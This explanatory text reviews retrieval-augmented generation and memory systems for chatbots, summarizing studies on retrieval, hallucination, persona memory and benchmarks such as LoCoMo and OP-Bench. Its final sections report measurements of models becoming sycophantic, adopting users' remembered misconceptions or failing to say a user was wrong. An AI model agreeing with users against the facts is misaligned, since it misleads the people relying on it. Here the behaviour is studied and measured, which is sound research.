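A persona prompt or a steering vector affects every reply, but other information, such as a user's peanut allergy, matters only occasionally, as when the conversation turns to food. A chatbot can keep thousands of such facts outside the model and look up a few of them for each message, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The facts may be about the world, such as sentences from Wikipedia, or about the user, such as notes from earlier conversations.

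### Searching a store of facts

A program computes a vector for each stored item. When a message arrives, the program computes a vector for it, finds the items whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the message's vector, and adds those items to the model's input. Most systems limit how many items they add, and many also require a minimum similarity.

Suppose a user asks, "What could I cook for my friends tonight?" The store holds three facts, with these similarities to the question:

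- The user is allergic to peanuts (0.42).
- The user once waited tables in Lyon (0.38).
- The user drives an old Ford (0.05).

With a minimum similarity of 0.3, the model receives the first two facts. The allergy improves the reply, because the model can leave out satay. The job in Lyon makes it worse if the model suggests an elaborate French dinner to someone who wanted a quick meal. Both facts relate to food, and similarity measures only that. A minimum of 0.4 would exclude the job, but it might also exclude the allergy when the next question is about a picnic.

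A memory about the user can reduce the uncertainty about the right reply, because two people can send the same message and have different allergies. Wikipedia is the same for everyone, so a passage found by searching it with the conversation adds no information in the strict sense, and neither does a predicted emotion label. The passage can still help a great deal, because no small network has memorized Wikipedia.

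### Wizard of Wikipedia

For *Wizard of Wikipedia* (2018), Dinan, Roller and colleagues collected 22,311 conversations in which one crowdworker, the wizard, could read Wikipedia and the other, the apprentice, could not. Before each reply, a search program showed the wizard about 61 sentences. The wizard either clicked on the most relevant one and based the reply on it, or replied without choosing one.

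The models filled the wizard's role. In the two-stage version, one network picked a sentence and a separately trained one wrote the reply. The end-to-end version used a single network for both steps. Dinan and colleagues tested each version with the sentence it had picked and with the sentence the human wizard had picked. Some test conversations were about topics from the training data and others about new topics.

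| Model and source of the sentence | Perplexity, familiar topics | F1 (%), familiar topics | Perplexity, new topics | F1 (%), new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No knowledge | 41.8 | 17.8 | 87.0 | 14.0 |
| Two-stage, model's choice | 46.5 | 18.9 | 84.8 | 17.3 |
| Two-stage, human's choice | 28.6 | 30.6 | 43.7 | 28.0 |
| End-to-end, model's choice | 63.5 | 16.9 | 97.3 | 14.4 |
| End-to-end, human's choice | 23.1 | 35.5 | 32.8 | 32.2 |

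Dinan and colleagues conclude that their two-stage and end-to-end models both outperform the model without knowledge, but the perplexities don't support this when the models had to pick their own knowledge sentence. Compared with the model without knowledge, the two-stage model needed 0.15 more bits per token on familiar topics and only 0.04 fewer on new ones, while the end-to-end model did worse on both. When given the sentence the human wizard had picked, the two-stage model needed 0.55 fewer bits per token on familiar topics and 0.99 fewer on new ones. But the wizard chose that sentence in order to write about it, so it reveals part of the reply.

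Choosing the sentence was the weak point, since the best selector picked the same sentence as the human only about a quarter of the time. The network that writes the reply also seems to have relied too much on the sentence it was given. When Dinan and colleagues hid that sentence during part of the training, perplexity on familiar topics fell from 54.8 to the 46.5 in the table.

Models that rank existing replies benefited more clearly from outside knowledge. On new topics, a transformer picked the true reply from 100 candidates in 54.0% of cases without knowledge, 69.8% with knowledge sentences it had weighted itself, and 82.3% with the knowledge sentence the human had chosen.

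Crowdworkers chatted with the models and rated from 1 to 5 how much they liked the conversation. Knowledge raised the generative model's rating from 2.11 to 2.92 on familiar topics, even though its perplexity had got worse there, and from 2.54 to 2.93 on new ones. The ranking model's rating hardly changed (3.33 to 3.43 on familiar topics and 3.12 to 3.14 on new ones), though it remained above the generative model's. Human partners scored 4.13 on familiar topics and 4.34 on new ones. A retrieved fact may not be enough, as in one printed chat where a person is looking for a better showerhead and the model replies that the ancient Greeks were the first people to have showers.

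### Invented facts with and without retrieval

Without a source, a model often generates false facts. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) includes a BART reply in which the French footballer Thierry Henry was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. With retrieval, BART's reply has the correct birth year, 1977.

Shuster and colleagues had researchers from their own lab judge 100 replies per model, all on new topics from the Wizard data. Of the two retrieval designs in the table, FiD-RAG gives the decoder all the retrieved passages together, while RAG-Token averages the word probabilities that each passage produces.

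| Model | Contains a false fact | Contains correct knowledge | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART without retrieval | 68.2% | 34.1% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Token, 5 passages | 17.0% | 93.2% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token, 25 passages | 21.5% | 88.7% | 81.9% |
| FiD-RAG, 5 passages | 7.9% | 96.1% | 78.0% |
| FiD-RAG, 25 passages | 19.8% | 81.4% | 81.4% |

The drop in false facts is far too large to be due to chance. The drop in engagingness is uncertain, at about 1.4 standard errors for these two designs with five passages. However, most of the other retrieval models also scored below plain BART. Shuster and colleagues think some models stuck too closely to the retrieved text.

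Retrieving 25 passages instead of 5 more than doubled FiD-RAG's rate of false facts, a difference of 2.5 standard errors. With RAG-Token, raters also found more errors at 25 passages, but perplexity and F1 improved, so a developer who tuned the system on those two scores would have chosen the less accurate version.

Web search now serves the same purpose for large language models. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models difficult questions about law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-ups. Outside programming, the models had to cite a source for each factual claim. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source didn't exist or didn't support it, so a true claim could still count as one. Search lowered the average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. Both models date from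 late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Search mostly stopped models from inventing sources. On research questions, GPT-5.2's rate of bad references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but 51.6% of its claims still went beyond what the cited source supported. On legal questions, search didn't help GPT-5.2 (33.5% without it and 35.6% with it). Mistakes also carried over between turns because the models' earlier answers were part of their input. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation.

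### Retrieving facts about the speaker before the reply

A store of facts about people has to be built from past conversations. Cha et al. (2025), in *Generating, retrieving persona and generating responses for long-term open-domain dialogue*, built such a system for Multi-Session Chat, a dataset in which pairs of crowdworkers play characters over up to five sessions. Llama 2 reads the earlier sessions and writes short sentences about each speaker. A search network picks the sentences that fit the latest message, and a small model, GPT-2 or BART, writes the reply. The search network learned from about 47,000 pairs of a message and a fact that came up in the reply, so it looks for facts a reply might use, even if they don't resemble the message.

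The abstract reports a gain of about 0.6% to 1% in ROUGE-1, but the results list BLEU and ROUGE-L instead. Average single-word BLEU across the sessions was 0.8 to 1.1 points higher, depending on the model, than for models given as much of the old conversation as fit into 1,024 tokens.

Part of this gain must come from the short sentences making the same facts easier to use, rather than from access to more of the history. In the second session, the earlier conversation averages only 445 tokens, so all of it usually fit in the baseline's input, but BART's score still rose from 16.62 to 17.17. By the fifth session, when the history averages about 1,600 tokens, the gain had grown to 0.92 points.

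Selection became more important as the store grew. Giving BART every stored sentence instead of the selected ones made its results 0.19 points worse in the second session and 0.76 points worse in the fifth, where BART was barely ahead of the baseline. In one example, somebody asks a computer engineering student, "How is school going?" The model mentions engineering assignments when given the selected sentences, but brings up a plan to start a company with a best friend when given all of them. Cha et al. count the reply about the company as off-topic, although some people might find it livelier.

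Four annotators rated, on a scale from 0 to 4, BART's replies in 100 conversations. Relevance to the history rose from 1.11 to 1.48, consistency from 2.68 to 2.82 and fluency from 2.23 to 2.29. Cha et al. don't report how much the ratings varied. If the standard deviation between conversations was about 1, the gain in relevance would be 2.6 standard errors and the gain in consistency only 1. Relevance stayed low partly because greetings and many other replies don't need the history.

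### Drafting first and retrieving afterwards

A search with the latest message tends to return facts close to that message. Chen, Nishida and colleagues (2025), in *Post Persona Alignment for Multi-Session Dialogue Generation*, searched after drafting a reply instead. GPT-3.5 drafts the reply from the current conversation alone. The program uses the draft to search the speaker's profile and past facts, keeps up to five results with a similarity above 0.2, and has GPT-3.5 revise the draft with them. Shuster and colleagues had tried a similar loop for Wikipedia, using the first reply as the query for a second search.

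Chen and colleagues tested the method on conversations between simulated characters, written by a language model and averaging 11.9 sessions each. C is again the consistency score based on supported and contradicted persona lines.

| Method | C | Word entropy | Overlap with persona facts | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one prompt | 0.221 | 5.18 | 0.092 | 0.241 |
| Search with the conversation, then reply | 0.182 | 5.03 | 0.081 | 0.210 |
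| Draft, search with the conversation, revise | 0.363 | 5.57 | 0.134 | 0.205 |
| Draft, search with the draft, revise | 0.456 | 5.75 | 0.146 | 0.182 |

The full method doubled C compared with putting everything in one prompt. A version that revised a draft but searched with the conversation instead of the new query achieved about two thirds of the full method's lead over ordinary retrieval. Revision therefore seems to matter more than the new search query.

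Revised replies may also score well because they are long. When one character asks another about signing up for improv classes, the new method's reply has 66 words and names three acquaintances, while the single prompt's reply has 24 words. A longer reply can support more persona lines and use more varied words. Overlap with the reference reply fell, and Chen and colleagues report no human ratings, so it is unclear whether people would prefer the revised replies in conversation.

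### What memory systems remember

Commercial memory systems such as Mem0 and MemOS do the same for assistants by extracting notes from a user's conversations and retrieving some of them in later ones. The useful facts here are about the user, whereas in Persona-Chat, the partner's profile helped little.

The benefit is clearest when a question can't be answered without information from earlier conversations. LoCoMo, a test built on long conversations across many sessions, measures whether a system can recall, update and apply facts about a person. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) ran it with GPT-4o mini and four ways of storing memories. They also built a test of whether a system leaves memories alone when they don't help, which the next part explains. Higher scores are better in both columns.

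| Memory system | Recall (LoCoMo, model judge's score) | Restraint (OP-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.1 |
| Plain search of past conversations | 48.7 | 56.0 |
| Mem0 | 6.1 | 46.3 |
| MemU | 56.8 | 40.5 |
| MemOS | 77.9 | 41.9 |

Scores depend heavily on how a system organizes its notes. On questions about time, MemOS scored 78.5 and plain search 31.8, perhaps because MemOS also records the period each memory applies to. On questions that combine facts from several places, MemOS scored 68.8 and plain search 34.3. Mem0's result is so low that it almost certainly failed to find the relevant facts in this set-up.

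In *Bounded Conversational Memory with Hybrid Retrieval and Evidence Highlighting*, Mudunuri, Guntupalli and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of presentation by keeping the search program the same and changing only how the retrieved memories were arranged for the model. Accuracy rose by 24.6 percentage points on LongMemEval, another test of long-term memory, and by 15.9 points on LoCoMo questions that combine several facts. The system also stored 4.8 times fewer items.

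These are large gains in something users need, because they have to repeat themselves when an assistant forgets an allergy or a preference. But the test questions are deliberately about the past, so the tests can't detect whether a system also mentions the past when nobody asked.

### Memories where they don't belong

OP-Bench uses 1,700 questions for 20 users to test for three faults: bringing up irrelevant personal details, giving nearly the same personalized answer to different questions, and agreeing with the user when the user is wrong. Adding memory lowered the overall score by 26% to 61% across the models and memory systems tested.

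The comparison exaggerates the damage in one respect, because a model without memory has no personal details to mention and so scores almost 100 for avoiding irrelevant ones. Comparing memory systems with each other is more informative. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o mini scored 77.6 with plain search and 38.0 with MemU.

Hu and colleagues found that the systems retrieved memories even when none was relevant, leaving the model to ignore them. After adjusting for length, the models gave memory more than twice as much attention as the question. A stricter similarity threshold would remove some of these memories but not the misleading ones. For questions that only seemed to concern the user's interests, the memories MemU retrieved had an average similarity of around 80%, much like the job in Lyon.

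### Agreement with the remembered user

Memory can also make a model more sycophantic, as warmth training can. *PersistBench* (2026) distinguishes three triggers: a stored belief, a preference tied to the user's identity, and a claim to expertise. The user doesn't have to repeat any of these in the current message for it to have this effect.

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception about science, medicine or morals. The model later answered a related question with either the old conversation or a memory system's notes in its input. The figures are the share of questions that GPT-5.2 had answered correctly without context but now got wrong in the way the user's mistake suggested.

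| Input | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The moral questions came from a collection that excludes controversial norms, so adopting the user's view was an error rather than a matter of taste. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of adopting the user's view rose from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0.

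The notes contain less information than the conversation and often omit the correction. Mem0 was almost as harmful when the assistant had argued against the user's mistake (42.1%) as when it had supported it (43.7%). Zep, which seems to keep more of what the assistant said, was less harmful when the assistant had argued against the mistake (15.7%) than when it had supported it (24.8%). Mem0's figure dropped to 6.9% when the user had admitted the mistake. Extraction is only part of the cause, because the prompt that introduced the memories also raised agreement.

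The same deference helps when the user is right. When the model first answered wrongly and the stored belief was correct, memory corrected the answer in 72% to 87% of moral cases and 38% to 43% of scientific ones. The full conversation did equally well on the scientific questions (40.1%).

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested context from real users. Thirty-eight American students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models answered without context, with a student's full conversations, or with a short memory profile made from those conversations. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

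| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with full conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

In three of the five models, a short profile again did more harm than the conversations it was based on. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts in the profile. Some of the effect doesn't depend on personal information, since unrelated conversations of the same length raised Llama's rate by 15 points and Gemini's by 9.

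GPT-5.1's stability here is only limited reassurance, given GPT-5.2's results with Mem0. The students' profiles gave general descriptions of a person, while the notes in Bensal and colleagues' test contained the mistake that the question was about.

Jain and colleagues found that the effect did not differ significantly by gender or political views, but a sample of 38 students is too small to rule out a difference. Political explanations shifted with the user only when the model had correctly inferred the user's views. In those cases, students rated the explanations 0.25 to 0.5 points closer to their own opinions on a four-point scale. Some people may like an explanation in familiar terms, so whether this shift is a fault depends on what the user wanted.

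A good memory system therefore has to determine when a memory should affect the reply. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether an assistant can use, update or suppress a retrieved memory as the task requires. Hu and colleagues tried filtering and compressing memories after retrieval, but this helped only partly and often weakened useful personalization. Bensal and colleagues had more success by changing what the system stores. Storing the assistant's replies along with the user's messages, or storing a summary of the whole conversation, substantially reduced false agreement, and recall of facts stayed as good or improved.
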